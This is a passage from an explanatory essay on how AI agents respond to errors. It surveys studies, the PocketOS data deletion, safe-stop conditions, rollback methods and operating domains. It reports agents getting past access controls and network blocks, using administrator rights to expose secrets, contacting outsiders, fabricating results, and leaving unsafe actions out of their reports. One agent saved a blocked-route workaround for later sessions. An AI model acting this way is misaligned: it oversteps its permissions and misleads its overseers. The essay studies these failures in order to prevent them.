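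The grading was reasonably reliable. Human experts agreed with the grading model on 96.5% of the behaviours they checked and on 89.2% of the severity ratings. A second model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, reviewed 150 of the meltdown runs and agreed that a meltdown had taken place in 82% of them. If the second model were right every time, the reported meltdown rate would drop from 65% to about 53%, though the second model might also have found meltdowns in runs that the first had passed.

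The word "unsafe" may not fit everything on the list, which includes searching widely for another copy of a missing public file, which some users would call diligence, and advising the user to loosen a file's permissions. A plan can also count even if the agent never carried it out. With GPT-5, however, between 74% and 98% of planned behaviours led to an attempt, depending on the harness, and between 58% and 85% of attempts succeeded.

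In one plainly bad run, a website blocked the agent for making too many requests. The agent widened its search until it found the site owner's résumé, then emailed the owner to ask for the file. The email tool was simulated, and the team's later audit of network traffic found no unauthorised contact with outsiders. In another bad run, an agent without permission to read a file found that it could obtain administrator rights. It used them and exposed several unrelated secrets, including the researchers' access key.

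In an early trial, an agent that could not find a text file on a researcher's website collected every text file from that researcher's public code repositories. One file contained a well-known AI safety test with questions about biological weapons. OpenAI's systems flagged and blocked the account, and university administrators and campus security eventually became involved.

Cruise's software misjudged what had happened in the collision, but in most of the Cornell scenarios the error message was accurate and left little to misdiagnose. For example, when a message correctly reported that a file was locked, the agent looked for a way around the lock. Agents did misdiagnose errors in some runs. One received a search engine's web page instead of a dataset, treated the page's code as data, and presented the meaningless results as findings. But preventing every misdiagnosis would leave most of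 the problem in place, because the harm often comes from agents treating an accurate error message as an obstacle.

### Differences between models and harnesses

Every combination of model and harness in the study had meltdowns. The evidence on whether newer models do better is discouraging, but thin. Of the 13 behaviours, the five that demand technical skill, such as getting around a site's access controls, became steadily more common from GPT-4o through GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, and from the smallest version of GPT-5.4 to the largest. Setting GPT-5 to reason for longer did not reduce the rate. Jha and colleagues note that limited resources restricted the number of runs, particularly for models other than GPT-5, and that this weakens their evidence for a trend.

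Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 took part only in the pilot, in 80 runs covering four of the seven errors. It had a meltdown in 53 of those runs (66%). It left 32% of the unsafe behaviours out of its final reports, a smaller share than the other models did. Half of the pilot runs used a mode in which Claude Code persists until it reaches a goal the user has set. The graders found 52 unsafe behaviours in those runs and 39 in the rest. In one persistence-mode run, the agent was looking for a dataset that had never existed. It stopped at a network block and noted it down, but the mode restarted it. It then found a way past the block and saved the method in a memory file for later sessions.

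The harness also affected how agents failed. Among four harnesses running GPT-5, OpenAI's Codex accounted for 94 of the 110 false claims, and the HAL Generalist Agent accounted for 111 of the 192 cases of contacting outsiders or preparing to. A developer therefore can't predict how an agent will go wrong from its model alone.

Across all models, the agents left about half of the unsafe behaviours out of their final reports. Unsuccessful plans explain only part of this, since the agents also failed to report 41% of the unsafe behaviours they carried out successfully.

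The runs with meltdowns tended to be long, so the team calculated what would happen if the harness ended every run after a fixed number of steps. A limit of ten steps would have prevented 20% of the meltdowns but cut short 11% of the successful error-free runs. A limit of three would have prevented 70% of the meltdowns but cut short half of the successful runs.

The experiment also covered only a handful of short tasks, with one error at a time and no user who could answer questions during the run. None of the 13 behaviours is the deletion of data, so the 64.9% does not estimate how often an agent would do what happened at PocketOS. Jha and colleagues call their findings a lower bound on what can occur in the real world. That is fair for the range of behaviours, since more errors and tasks would probably reveal others, but it does not show that agents in ordinary use melt down at least this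 often.

### How often agents recover well

Agents need to be able to recover from errors. An agent that gave up whenever a file was missing would be useless, and there is good evidence that continuing after an error often works.

Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, examined 1,259 recorded runs in which agents browsed websites, edited documents and worked across several applications. They found 1,403 errors, none of them planted, and the agents corrected 725 of them (52%) without help. In one example, an agent looking for a flight typed the departure airport into the browser's address bar. It recognised the mistake at the next step and reopened the airline's site three steps later.

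Agents recovered from errors more often in desktop and browser tasks (55%) than in a separate set of web tasks (33%). Among the models that attempted the desktop tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from 46% of its errors, Kimi K2.5 from 61% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 66%. Recovery was usually quick, with a median of two steps for desktop tasks and three for web tasks, though one recovery took 78. Agents that recovered from all their errors completed 60% of their tasks. Those that recovered from only some completed 18%, about the same as the 21% for those that recovered from none.

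After recovering from one error, agents recovered from 76% of later errors of the same type and 48% of later errors of a different type. Duan and colleagues suggest that agents reuse what worked the first time. Another explanation is that some types of error are easier to fix, so agents tend to recover from them both times.

Software can partly predict which errors will persist. The researchers built a predictor that used only the task and the last few steps up to the error. It identified between 59% and 75% of the errors that the agent would fail to resolve, depending on the model. A harness could use such a predictor to decide when to call for help, though it would still miss at least a quarter of these errors.

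These results do not contradict the Cornell experiment because the two studies measure different things. Duan and colleagues scored whether the error went away, but not what else the agent changed. By that measure, the PocketOS agent would have recovered successfully if deleting the volume had removed the credential mismatch. The errors also differ in that correcting the agent's own slip, such as a word in the wrong box, rarely requires anything risky, while getting past a locked file may mean bypassing a barrier that somebody put there on purpose.

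Recovery can fail much more often when the fault lies in the model itself. In *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026) corrupted single numbers in three models to imitate memory faults. When an agent produced a malformed tool call, it completed the task in only 3% to 26% of cases, depending on the model. Other faults produced well-formed actions with the wrong content, such as an incorrect amount, and there was no error message to prompt a correction.

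### How an error message reaches the model

How the harness presents an error also affects what the agent does next. In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) studied this with 13 freely available models, all much smaller than the leading commercial ones. They divided errors by whether the agent should try again (a temporary outage), change its request (an empty field), or stop and tell the user (access denied).

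Normally the harness only adds the error to the text as the result of the tool call. When it did this, five of the six models in the first study retried after a temporary outage in at most 37% of cases. When the researchers removed the failed call and gave the same facts about the error in a note in the user's message, those five models almost always took the right action.

Removing the failed call and adding a note with guidance had a serious side effect in one family of models, Meta's Llama. Llama-3.3-70B correctly stopped after a hopeless error in 95% of cases under the normal arrangement, but in only 2% after this change. A smaller Llama model stopped in 0 of 60 cases, even when explicitly told not to call any tool again. Keeping the failed call in the text and placing the note after it as a new message largely solved the problem for both models.

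Woo and colleagues then built this last arrangement into the software that runs the model and tested it with a coding agent. The agent had to fetch data from a service and write a results file, but in some runs the service refused access. Under the normal arrangement, the agent reported the refusal in 67% of runs with one model and 50% with another. In the remaining runs it wrote a results file anyway, and it must have made up the contents because it had no data. With the added note, it reported the refusal in all 12 runs and made nothing up.

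Twelve runs on six tasks are very few. On one public benchmark, the note raised the success rate after visible errors by 10 to 14 percentage points, but on another it had no measurable effect. On the first benchmark, the software gave the right guidance for 30% of errors, the wrong guidance for 4%, and none for the rest. The researchers did not measure side effects, and they warn that an agent told to try again could make the same payment twice.

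Even so, the study suggests another place to look for the gap in an agent's specification. When an agent invents results after a refusal, the model may not be the only cause. Someone also chose, perhaps without thinking about it, to pass on the refusal as ordinary tool output with no indication of what the agent should do next. A developer can change that without retraining the model, provided that they test each model separately.

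### Developers' tests of destructive actions

When Crane first reported the deletion, Railway's chief executive replied that it should have been impossible and added, "We have evals for this". Evals are standardised tests of how a system behaves. It is unclear from the reply what these evals covered, but they evidently did not prevent an agent from deleting a live volume through the older interface. A test of destructive actions can only cover the routes its designers thought of, so it has the same weakness as the specification it is meant to check.

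Abdelwahab writes that Railway also continuously tests the agent built into its own product against cases taken from real use, and that a user has to review any destructive operation before it takes effect. His post gives no pass rates, so an outsider can't tell how often the agent proposes an unwanted deletion.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the model's tests and risks, provides a broader record. According to Jha and colleagues, it catalogues many harmful and deceptive behaviours, which Anthropic loosely characterises as attempts to complete a user's task by unwanted means. This suggests that Anthropic has seen much the same thing as the Cornell team. However, a catalogue does not show how often these behaviours occur, and the developer may have chosen the tests because they were difficult.

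### From test rates to everyday use

The rate at which agents do lasting damage in everyday use is the product of three rates: how often a task runs into an error, how often the agent responds to an error unsafely, and how often an unsafe response causes lasting damage. The Cornell figure of 64.9% is an estimate of the second rate, for seven particular errors and agents with broad access.

Duan and colleagues provide some evidence on the first quantity, as more than half of the runs they examined contained an error. But many of those errors were slips such as typing in the wrong box, so it would be a mistake to multiply that share by the Cornell rate. The third quantity is the least known. The Cornell team rated the severity of each behaviour but did not investigate how much harm it would have done to a real user.

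The same rate of unsafe responses in a test is compatible with very different rates of lasting damage. As a hypothetical example, suppose an agent meets a Cornell-type error in one task out of ten and responds unsafely 65% of the time. If one unsafe response in 1,000 does lasting damage, about 7 runs in every 100,000 will be damaging. If one in ten does, the figure rises to 650 in every 100,000.

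We can't tell from public incidents how often agents do harm while recovering from ordinary errors, because nobody knows how many runs went without incident. Crane, Lemkin and Grigorev wrote about their losses, but a user whose agent solved a login problem without trouble had no reason to write about it. A robotaxi company can at least divide its collisions by the miles its cars have driven. A similar rate for agents would require a count of their tasks, along with records of the errors they met and the access they had.

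Such a count would also need a reliable way to detect harm. PocketOS discovered its loss at once because the whole database was gone. A loosened security setting or a secret copied into a log is much easier to miss, and the agents in the Cornell experiment failed to report 41% of their unsafe actions. A count based on agents' reports to their users would therefore be too low, and one based on users' complaints probably would be too.

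## What a safe stop would be for a software agent

An agent that meets an error could stop and leave the decision to a person instead of working around it, much as an automated vehicle in trouble is meant to reach a minimal risk condition. Koopman considers that name misleading because SAE's definition requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, not the lowest risk available. He calls the condition "at best, a relative statement". For example, the Cruise car ended its pullover in a stable stop with a tyre on at least one of the pedestrian's legs.

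A software agent can likewise stop only in a narrow sense. Once the harness stops calling the model, the agent makes no new tool calls, but as Perez (2026) points out in *The Law of Stop*, it leaves behind tasks it has already scheduled and instructions it has already sent. Developers have little legal guidance on this. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or similar procedure that brings them to a halt "in a safe state", but does not define that state. Perez examined forty legal and policy instruments on AI and found binding requirements on stopping in only seven. None fully specified how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve, or when the system may resume.

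### Conditions for a safe stop

A safe stop is a state in which a person can leave the agent without further harm while deciding what happens next. Four conditions make this testable:

1. Every change the agent began is either complete or undone.
2. No lock remains in place, and no process that needs supervision runs unattended.
3. A person who can act on the problem knows about the stop.
4. The record of what the agent did is intact.

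A tester can check all four conditions without relying on the model's account by halting the agent at arbitrary points in a task and inspecting the systems it touched and the messages it sent. The fourth condition also has a precedent in the Cruise case, where Koopman found no mention of a methodical plan for preserving evidence, such as the vehicle's configuration and the communication logs, beyond downloading the car's data.

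Published criteria cover part of this list. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a framework for testing agents, passes an interrupted agent if it only observes, pauses, holds or cancels queued work, saves its progress, reports its status and asks for permission to resume. Read literally, these criteria would fail an agent that undid a half-finished change, because undoing it is also a change. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) assigns that job to whoever controls the agent's environment, who must be able to reverse the agent's effects as well as halt it. The two positions are compatible if the model stops acting and ordinary software undoes the change.

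Developers also need to check that a halt stops everything. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) reports a test of this on Crewroom, the author's own harness. In one mode, when a user interrupted a 30-second command, the harness immediately returned the result "aborted before completion", but the command kept running and finished in all three trials. A model that receives such a result might run the command again, and a person might assume that nothing had happened. Three trials on one author's software can't show how common the problem is, but other developers could easily repeat the test.

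### When halting is safe and when it does harm

An agent that only reads can halt safely at almost any moment. If an agent summarising 40 contracts halts after 17, it has changed nothing, so nobody has to complete or undo a partial change. If it has reported the halt and kept its list of the 17, somebody can resume the work the next day.

An immediate halt is riskier during a database migration, which changes how a database stores its data. Say an agent is splitting a shop's customer names into first names and surnames, and halts after 600,000 of a million records. The shop's software now finds some names in the old form and some in the new, and may fail on either. If the agent had locked the customer table while it worked, no new customers can register until someone removes the lock. Halting immediately causes an outage here, while finishing the migration or undoing it would not.

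Suppose an agent is moving $80,000 from a company's savings account to its payroll account at another bank, and must send one instruction to withdraw the money and another to deposit it. The money has left the first account, but the second instruction times out. If the agent stops there, the money may be in neither account when wages are due the next morning, but if it resends the instruction, it may pay twice.

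In the last case, the agent provides a continuous service. It adjusts the number of servers behind a ticket shop as demand changes. It halts at 9:55, and tickets for a popular concert go on sale at 10:00. All its changes are complete, it holds no locks, it has notified the staff and its log is intact. The shop still crashes when sales open because nothing is adding servers to meet the demand.

Chemical plants have the same problem. As Perez explains, a running plant keeps heat, pressure and reactive material under control, so an abrupt halt can cause the accident it was supposed to prevent. Trained operators therefore shut the plant down in a prescribed order. The ticket agent needs a similar sequence, such as raising the number of servers to a generous fixed level, handing control to a person or a simpler program, and halting only once that replacement has taken over. The second condition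 covers this case, but a tester who looks only for leftover processes would miss the failure, so the tester also has to check what depended on the agent.

### Transactions, compensating actions and snapshots

Databases have long used transactions to prevent half-finished migrations. The agent opens a transaction and makes its changes, which the database keeps provisional. If all of them succeed, the agent commits the transaction and they take effect together. If the agent's connection closes first, the database discards the changes and releases the agent's locks. The migration therefore converts either all of the records or none. A halted agent whose connection stays open can go on holding its locks, so the database also needs a time limit.

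A transaction can undo changes only in the database that runs it. If the migration also sent each customer an email, discarding the changes would not bring the emails back. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and Liu, 2026) tries to extend transactions to an agent's whole task. Its system keeps local changes reversible and holds back effects on the outside world until it has checked the complete sequence of actions. It can hold back an email that announces a result, but not one whose reply the agent needs before it can continue.

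When a task spans several independent services, engineers often use a "saga", an approach that *POLAR* (2026) traces to Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987). A saga divides a long job into smaller transactions and pairs each with a compensating action. An agent arranging a trip might proceed as follows:

1. It books a flight, for which the compensating action is to cancel the flight.
2. It books a hotel, for which the compensating action is to cancel the room.
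3. It tries to book a car and fails.
4. The software cancels the hotel and then the flight, working backwards through the completed steps.

SagaLLM, an agent system described in *POLAR*, prepares compensating actions when it plans the task and runs them in reverse order after a failure. Another system, STRATUS, keeps a stack of the actions it has carried out so that a separate undo agent can reverse them.

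Compensation repairs a situation without erasing what happened. The airline may keep a fee, and another traveller may have gone elsewhere because the room was taken. The cancellation can also time out, adding a second uncertainty to the first, and it may need its own authorisation, as *Agent libOS* (2026) requires. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) raises the problem that undoing one agent's steps can disturb another's when several are working at once. Some actions, such as sending a confidential file to the wrong person, cannot be reversed.

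A snapshot is a copy of a system's state that someone can restore later. It suits changes for which nobody has written a compensating action, because restoring it requires no knowledge of what the agent did. But restoring it also removes everything other people have done since, so a shop that returns to last night's copy loses this morning's orders. The snapshot must also be out of the agent's reach. At PocketOS, the deletion of a storage volume also deleted the accessible backups.

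These remedies are old, but research on agents has been slow to adopt them. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory and state, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of the 435 works it coded. Those works are research papers, and commercial products may include rollback more often.

### Trial runs and confirmation

If an action can't be reliably reversed, the protection has to come before it. One such protection is a trial run, in which software lists the changes a command would make without making them. A trial run of the PocketOS deletion could have listed a live storage volume, which the agent had no reason to touch for its task in the test environment. But the result of a trial run can go out of date, since a folder that held only temporary files during the trial may hold someone's report a minute later.

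Confirmation adds a person's judgement. The harness prepares the action, shows the person what will happen, and carries it out only after approval. Approval has to come first because, as *Stop Means Stop* (2026) notes, rejecting an email that has already been sent achieves nothing. An agent may also have several actions in progress at once, so the paper proposes sending every outside effect through one external gate, where parallel actions also wait while the person decides.

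### When nobody knows whether an action happened

None of these mechanisms resolves the payroll transfer, because the agent doesn't know what, if anything, there is to undo. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* that after a timeout the action may have failed, may have succeeded or may still be on its way. Even asking the bank may not help, because the bank could reply that it has no such payment and then receive the delayed instruction a minute later.

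Repeating the instruction is safe if the bank supports idempotency keys. The agent attaches a unique key to the instruction and sends the same key when it tries again, so the bank recognises the repeat and does not make a second payment. This protection ends when the key expires, and a developer can't supply it from the agent's side if the bank doesn't offer it.

The developer can supply a good record. Joshi's rule is to log any action with outside effects before running it. If the harness logged a payment only afterwards, a crash between the payment and the log entry would leave no record of the payment. When the harness logs the action first, the restarted agent finds an entry with no recorded result, which the harness labels "outcome unknown, check before repeating".

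Zhu and colleagues tested how well agents handle such uncertainty in simulated tasks, using two language models small enough to run locally. The models received the available evidence in both conditions, and in one they also received a planning program's recommendation for the next step. Ordinary software blocked inadmissible actions in both conditions. The models reached a completion that the software could certify as safe in 30 of 58 cases with the recommendation and 9 of 58 without it.

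The planner had a large advantage over any real agent, because the researchers gave it a full list of the ways each simulated service might behave. In a separate test without language models, a set of fixed rules safely completed 28 of 37 cases, the same number as the planner, so sophisticated planning may not be the reason for the improvement.

Some of the simulated tasks had no safe way to finish, so the design has to include handing over to a person. Zhu and colleagues recommend that the handover list the requests the agent made, their known effects, what remains uncertain, what still needs doing, which next steps are permitted and what resources the agent has used. Just writing "The payment failed" would leave out most of this and might be false. For the payroll transfer, an accountant with the full list would know to call the second bank before anyone sends the money again.

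### Choosing between acting and waiting

Whether an agent should act on its own or wait for a person depends on how likely it is to be wrong and how serious a mistake would be. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) expresses risk as the probability of a violation multiplied by its expected severity. The same calculation works for a wrong diagnosis.

Suppose an agent is about to delete a storage volume that it believes is an unused copy, and there is a 1% chance that it is wrong. Waiting for someone to check would cost $200 in delay and staff time. If a mistake would destroy a company's live data and cost $500,000, the expected loss from deleting the volume is 1% of that, or $5,000. This is more than $200, so the agent should wait. If the worst outcome is $1,000 of work to recreate some test files, the expected loss is $10 and the agent should proceed.

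A recent snapshot, stored where the agent can't delete it, might reduce the $500,000 loss to $1,000 of restoration work, and the agent could then proceed. Waiting with the customer table locked may cost the shop far more than $200 an hour, so the agent has reason to reach a safe stop before asking for help.

A single figure for the loss can also mislead. Pan and colleagues note that agents' failures are often harmless and occasionally catastrophic. If 99 out of 100 wrong deletions cost $1,000 and the other costs $2 million, the average is about $21,000. At a 1% chance of error, the expected loss is about $210, and waiting is slightly better. Using only the typical loss of $1,000 would give an expected loss of $10.

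The agent has to estimate the 1% itself, but the estimate doesn't need to be precise when the stakes are clearly high or low. With $500,000 at risk, waiting is worthwhile if the chance of error is above 0.04%, while with $1,000 at risk, the chance has to be above 20%. The agent's estimate can therefore be wrong by a factor of 20 in either example without changing the decision.

Some errors are larger. An agent convinced that a live volume is a test copy might put the chance of a mistake at 0.01%, calculate an expected loss of only $50, and proceed. The same false belief distorts both its diagnosis and its estimate. Pan and colleagues recommend checking whether a system's stated confidence matches its observed performance, but this takes many recorded cases when the errors are rare. A developer therefore has good reason to have the harness require a check for deletions and large payments,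 whatever the agent's estimate.

Instead of acting or waiting, the agent may be able to gather more information safely. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) instructed agents to quit if they could not rule out negative consequences for any next action, but to continue if they could first learn more through safe actions. That rule fits the storage volume, since the agent can look up which environment it belongs to without changing anything, and the answer may settle whether to act.

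Waiting also helps only if the reviewer notices the mistake, and the calculation above assumed they always would. If the reviewer catches only one wrong deletion in 50, a $200 wait prevents an average loss of $100. Asking more often can make this worse. Joshi warns that a harness which requests approval for harmless commands trains people to click yes. Perez raises the opposite problem, that people lose vigilance when they monitor a process that rarely needs them. Neither Joshi nor Perez measured these effects in people supervising agents, so there is no established number of requests per day that a reviewer can handle well. But a request about a $1,000 mistake probably does more harm than the $200 wait alone, because it uses up attention the reviewer will need for the $500,000 request.

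### Keeping protections in force during recovery

Many tasks include a protective step, such as backing up a file before changing it. If the backup service fails and the agent changes the file anyway, it may be unable to restore the original, and stopping later is no longer a safe stop. *The Detour Is the Danger* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined whether agents keep such protections when they work around a failure. The study covered 756 runs, using seven language models on 12 tasks that involved file changes, uploads and database queries.

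When the researchers made the protective service fail, agents dropped the protection in 41 of the 249 runs that ended normally. When they placed failures at random, this happened in 9 of 247 runs. In 39 of these 50 runs, the agent still completed the task, so a user who checked only the result would have seen nothing wrong. Even when the researchers caused no failure, agents skipped required protections in 84 of 251 runs.

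Ma and colleagues then built ARGUS, a system that ties each protection to a particular effect, so the protection applies however the agent produces that effect. For example, an agent may replace a broken backup tool with an ordinary copy command, but it can't change the file until an intact copy of the original exists. ARGUS can test a proposed plan on copies of the files, and it checks the conditions again right before each real action.

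In a second experiment of 864 runs, agents never lost protection in the 576 runs with enforcement, and lost it 97 times in the other 288. A correctly built gate should prevent every loss, and the result holds only for actions that pass through it. The effect on useful work is more informative. When the protective service failed and the gate only blocked unsafe actions, agents running GPT-4o mini finished 9 of 35 tasks. When the system also guided them towards a permitted alternative, they finished 21 of 33 without losing protection. Other models improved less, and one had little room to improve.

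Rechecking permission just before acting also matters for an agent that has been waiting, because the permission may have lapsed. In scripted tests that included payments, a system without this check allowed all 112 operations that relied on outdated permission, while a version with the check rejected them all.

Ma and colleagues think an agent should stop when it no longer has authority or no safe route remains. If a step in a recovery plan fails, ARGUS stops the remaining steps and reports what it has already done. It does not guarantee that work across several systems will be either completed or reversed, so the payroll transfer could still stop with one leg sent.

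## Whether an operating domain can be defined for a general-purpose agent

A safe stop is useful only if something prompts the agent to make one. For an automated vehicle, one prompt is leaving its operating domain, the conditions its engineers designed it for. Developers could try to define a comparable domain for an agent, and researchers have proposed this for several kinds of AI system. But engineers use an operating domain for three purposes, and for an agent, some of these are much harder to achieve than others.

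### Three jobs of an operating domain

An operating domain records design assumptions, sets the scope of testing, and makes it possible to detect that the car has left the domain. For example, Cruise's first driverless permit excluded heavy rain. With an exclusion like this, engineers can assume that the sensors never have to work in a downpour, and testers can leave downpours out. The car can also check for heavy rain and stop driving when it starts.

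Suppose a company sells a coding agent that can edit files, run commands and browse the web. The company says it designed the agent for Python projects with automated tests, on computers that hold no live customer data.

The declaration works quite well as a record of design assumptions. A customer who connects the agent to a live database at least knows that the company did not plan for it. A partial statement of assumptions is better than none, though the declaration doesn't help much with the web, where a page may contain anything.

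Setting the scope of testing is harder for a general-purpose agent, though nobody can test every driving situation either. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) acknowledges this limit and calls for test cases that cover all the essential scenarios in the original design. Car makers often use a classification tree, in which testers divide the domain into categories such as weather and road type, subdivide each category, and pick test cases from the branches. The paper describes real domains as too complex for trees alone.

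A tree for the coding agent could start with operating systems, project sizes and types of task. *Generalizability of Large Language Model-Based Agents* (2025), a survey, similarly recommends that researchers who claim an agent generalises place the claim in a hierarchy, such as household tasks, then handling objects, then indoors. A developer who had tested an agent only on small bug fixes could then not advertise it for "software work".

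Such a tree is less informative about software than about roads. A car that can handle light rain at 20 mph and at 30 mph will probably handle it at 25 mph. But two software projects can be identical except for one line containing a database address, and that line can determine whether a delete command clears test data or a company's bookings.

*AutoODD* (Martin, Patrikar and Scherer, 2025) starts from test results instead. A language-model agent generates test cases for another model and searches for cases in which that model fails, so that auditors can work out the model's domain without relying on a declaration. This could expose a limit that the developer had missed. However, the system is meant for specialised models, and testing a general-purpose agent would require searching far more cases.

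Koopman and Widen write that even a reasonable safety stop can be complex, but that recognising when a vehicle has exceeded its limits is harder still. Machine-learning software has trouble recognising that something matters if it was missing from the training data. For example, if too few people in the training images wore yellow, the software might not recognise someone in yellow as a construction worker directing traffic, or even as a person.

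Some exits from the coding agent's operating domain would be easy to detect. For example, ordinary software can check whether a file is written in Python. It is much harder to check whether a command will reach live customer data, which is the condition that matters most. The PocketOS agent reached live data from a test environment with a single valid command.

A developer can state an agent's design assumptions and use them to plan some of the tests. But an automatic safe stop depends on detecting when the agent leaves its operating domain.

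### The argument from unlistable conditions

A sceptic can turn these difficulties into a general argument:

1. A safety claim needs stated conditions.
2. Nobody can list the conditions in which a general-purpose agent will work.
3. So nobody can make a safety claim for a general-purpose agent.

Safety engineers widely accept the first premise. Heyn, Subbiah and colleagues (2022), in *Setting AI in context*, write that developers of automated driving need to know the operating context before they can guarantee performance and safety. Engineers usually set out such guarantees in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe. A British defence standard cited by Koopman and Widen limits a safety case to "a given application in a given operating environment".

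The second premise also looks strong. *Sapien* (2026), a paper on controlling general-purpose agents, gives the example of a user who asks an agent to "execute the bank transfer that I emailed Alice about". The developer can't know the amount or the recipient in advance, and the agent can't know them until it finds the email. This complicates hazard analysis, the search for ways a system could cause harm, as Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) explain in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*. Analysts can predict the hazards of a system with a specific function from that function and the place where the system will operate. For a general-purpose system, they would have to consider every function anyone might ask of it, in every environment.

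The argument is weak because "conditions" is ambiguous. If the word means every situation the system will meet, the second premise is true but the first is too demanding, since regulators licensed Cruise and Waymo even though the companies described only areas, roads, speeds and weather, not events. If it means broad limits like these, the first premise is reasonable but the second is false, because the developer of a coding agent can write down broad limits too.

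The sceptic can still question whether broad limits are enough to identify the hazards. Knowing a car's roads, speeds and weather narrows down the harm it can do, most of which involves hitting something or getting in the way. An agent's programming language and operating system tell us very little about the harm it can do, because the same agent on the same laptop could lose a student's homework or a hospital's appointments.

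Koopman and Widen reject the first premise for a different reason. They define a safety case without reference to a given environment because they want a vehicle to be acceptably safe whatever it encounters. The operating domain still matters to them as something the system may have to enforce. In slides on the same theme, *What's Missing From Computer-Based System Safety?*, Koopman (2025) asks what follows if the environment is "unknowable in full".

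This standard is better than a list of conditions but harder to meet. The developer has to show that the agent responds acceptably in environments nobody has described, instead of having to describe every environment.

The conclusion is also broader than the premises justify. Even if no single safety claim can cover everything an agent might do, someone may still be able to make one about its use in a particular job.

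### Assessing one application at a time

The most developed proposal of this kind is in Khlaaf's *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), published by the security firm Trail of Bits. The paper covers general models such as GPT-3 and Claude, not agents. Khlaaf accepts part of the sceptic's case. She thinks the lack of an operating domain has made the risks of these models intractable to evaluate, because the models have too many applications.

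Her answer is that nobody should try to evaluate them all together. Aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design against specific requirements, and they have no standard assessment for a "generic" vehicle. In the same way, a general model would need a separate risk assessment for each intended use. To organise these assessments, Khlaaf proposes an operating domain with five categories:

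- **Application or domain.** Her 17 examples include human health, law, finance and journalism.
- **Users and agents.** Eight roles cover the people who use, own or label something in the system, the people its data describe, and anyone who supervises it.
- **Vector.** This is the part of the system through which harm could arise, in six groups such as data, the model and the interface.
- **Protected characteristics.** There are 19, including race, disability and religion.
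- **Assets.** The seven types include data, money and computing power.

The assessors choose an application and decide which level of the system to examine, such as its design or its operation. They then work through the categories, looking for hazards that arise when categories combine, and enter each hazard as a row in a table. They rate each hazard's risk using four levels of severity and five of frequency. They then add measures to reduce the risk, rate it again, and repeat until no undesirable risk remains.

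The table below shows one of Khlaaf's examples, laid out vertically, beside the PocketOS deletion as an assessor might have entered it.

| Field | Khlaaf's example | PocketOS deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | The training data represent some groups poorly | An agent can use a token with more power than its task needs |
| Trigger | Somebody uses a skin cancer classifier on skin that is not white | A login detail in the test environment does not match |
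| Application | Human health | Manufacturing and commerce |
| User or agent | End user | End user |
| Vector | Training data | Programming interface |
| Protected characteristic | Race | None |
| Asset | Data | Data |
| Possible effect | The classifier misses a cancer | Rental firms lose their bookings |

In hindsight, the deletion fits the table easily. An assessor using the categories beforehand would have reached the combination of a programming interface and data, and might well have asked what happens if the agent deletes something. But the mismatched login that triggered the deletion belongs to none of the five categories. Triggers go in a separate field, which assessors have to fill from their own knowledge. The categories therefore help assessors identify who and what could be harmed, but are much less useful for identifying the events that lead to harm.

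The number of combinations is another difficulty. The 17 applications, eight roles and seven assets give 952 combinations, and adding the six groups of vectors and 19 protected characteristics raises the total to 108,528. Many of these would make no sense, and Khlaaf's method avoids most of the total by fixing the application first. That leaves 56 combinations of role and asset, which a team could realistically discuss, or 6,384 if vectors and protected characteristics are included.

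This saving depends on the agent staying within one application. A coding agent can work on software for hospitals, courts, banks and newspapers, so it could fall under all 17. The applications are also much broader than aircraft types, which each cover a single design. "Finance & Economics", for example, includes both a household budget and a trading system. Khlaaf encourages organisations to add finer subcategories, which would make each assessment more precise but require more assessments.

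She also leaves how to estimate likelihood to future research, although the risk ratings depend on it. Until that research is done, two careful teams could rate the same hazard quite differently.

Khlaaf's proposal answers the sceptic well when a company sells an agent for a specific job. A firm that deploys an agent only to update prices on its own website could do her assessment and make a limited safety claim. The proposal is much less useful for an agent whose user might ask it to repair a website and then file a tax return.

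### Smaller domains and other industries

Bloomfield and Rushby take this idea further with "micro-ODDs". They discuss backup guards, which are simple, conventionally engineered systems that step in when the AI makes a mistake. A single guard for all driving may step in too often and too crudely, for example by braking hard whenever it cannot identify something ahead.

Bloomfield and Rushby therefore suggest several guards, each designed for one narrow set of circumstances. In traffic, the guard could be forward-looking radar connected to the emergency brake, and on a highway it could be longer-range cameras connected to speed control. A separate detector would recognise the current circumstances and select the right guard. They think this detector's task might be simple enough to do without AI.

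Micro-ODDs suit an agent better than one large domain because a harness handles each action separately. The harness could have one guard for editing a project file, another for installing a program and a third for changing a database. Nobody would need to list the user's possible tasks in advance. But the detector would still have to distinguish a test database from a live one, which could be harder than distinguishing a highway from a traffic jam.

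The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) extends operating domains from cars to aviation in its concept paper on AI. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) cites the EASA paper, along with research on deriving a domain from a description of how an aviation system will operate and on monitoring the system while it runs. Such systems tend to have a fixed function. For example, engineers designing a camera system to find the runway during landing can specify the heights, speeds, airports and visibility it must handle. This work is good evidence that an operating domain doesn't have to involve roads, but it only weakly supports the idea that one can work for a system without a fixed job.

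*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea of an operating domain directly to language-model agents. In its example, a caregiver asks a service robot to visit three rooms before 15:00, check on the people there and bring water if needed. A language model makes the plan, and separate software then checks whether the robot's current surroundings lie within its certified domain. Room 15 is closed for a clinical procedure, so the software blocks that visit. The corridor to Room 12 is badly lit but still inside the domain, so the robot may use it at a limited speed.

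Their domain has five groups of conditions:

- the physical surroundings
- what the robot's sensors can detect
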